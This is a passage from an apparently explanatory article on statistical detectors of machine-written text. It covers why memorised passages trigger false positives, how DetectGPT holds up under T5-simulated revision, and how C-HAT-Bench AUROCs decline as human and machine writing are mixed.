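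The likely cause is that some texts appear so often in training data that language models can reproduce them word for word. Suppose that at each position in such a passage a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. The memorised passage never uses the alternative, so each word's log-probability is 0.22 above its expected value. After 100 words, Fast-DetectGPT's score is 3.3, about the level of the machine-written news articles in its original tests.

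DetectGPT has the same weakness, since the model should assign a lower likelihood to almost any rewrite of a memorised passage. Comparing a model's likelihoods alone cannot solve this, because they describe what the model would write, and it would write the memorised passage word for word. Hans and colleagues consider the result consistent with a machine-text detector's purpose and potentially useful for finding plagiarism. A student's new essay cannot be in an existing model's training data, though it may contain long quotations that are.

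### Revised and mixed text

People often revise what a chatbot gives them. To simulate this, Mitchell and colleagues removed spans of five words from machine-written news articles and had T5 refill them. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 when T5 had replaced nearly a quarter of the text, and it was the most accurate method tested at every level of revision. Real revision probably reduces accuracy more, because people reorganise sentences and add facts, while T5 fills the gaps with plausible words and leaves the surrounding text unchanged.

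If human and machine scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches only about 32% of machine-generated text at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 13% at 1%. Paraphrasing also tends to weaken detectors of this kind, though some much more than others.

*C-HAT-Bench* provides a 2026 test of text that people and machines wrote together. It starts from 5,000 human texts in Chinese (news, law, answers to questions, encyclopedia articles and literature) and has six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, continue, fill in, rewrite or recreate them. The benchmark counts every result as machine text. These are AUROCs:

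| How the text came about | Average log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine continues a short human opening | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Machine writes the last 50–75% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Machine fills scattered gaps, 50–75% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Machine writes the last 15–35% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Machine fills scattered gaps, 15–35% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
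| Machine polishes a human text | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Machine rewrites a human text freely | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Binoculars has a clear advantage when a machine wrote nearly all of the text, but no advantage when a machine wrote a quarter of it. Fast-DetectGPT does worse than raw likelihood throughout, probably because the machine text in this collection has low entropy.

Dilution accounts for much of Binoculars' decline. If only a quarter of the words come from a machine, the average score should move a quarter as far from the human average. On the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.87 for a fully machine-written text becomes 0.61, close to the 0.63 that Binoculars had when a machine wrote the ending. At 62.5% machine text, the calculation gives 0.76, against a measured 0.77. Binoculars did worse on scattered gaps than this calculation predicts, perhaps because the human words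 around each gap restrict what the model can write. Raw likelihood declined less than dilution alone would predict, and the benchmark doesn't test why.

Strict thresholds leave little of this signal. On texts whose final 15–35% was machine-written, accuracy at a false-positive rate of 1% was 52.6% for raw likelihood and 51.5% for both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. If human and machine texts were equally common in the test, raw likelihood caught about 6% of the mixed texts and the other two detectors each caught about 4%.

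Whether a lightly polished essay should be flagged depends on the rules of the course. *C-HAT-Bench* treats a human essay that a chatbot has lightly polished as machine text, but many teachers would allow that kind of help. Under their rules, the AUROC of 0.63 for polished text means that permitted help raises an honest student's score and makes a false accusation more likely. The edited drafts in HART suggest the same risk, since their raw likelihood depended mostly on the final wording.
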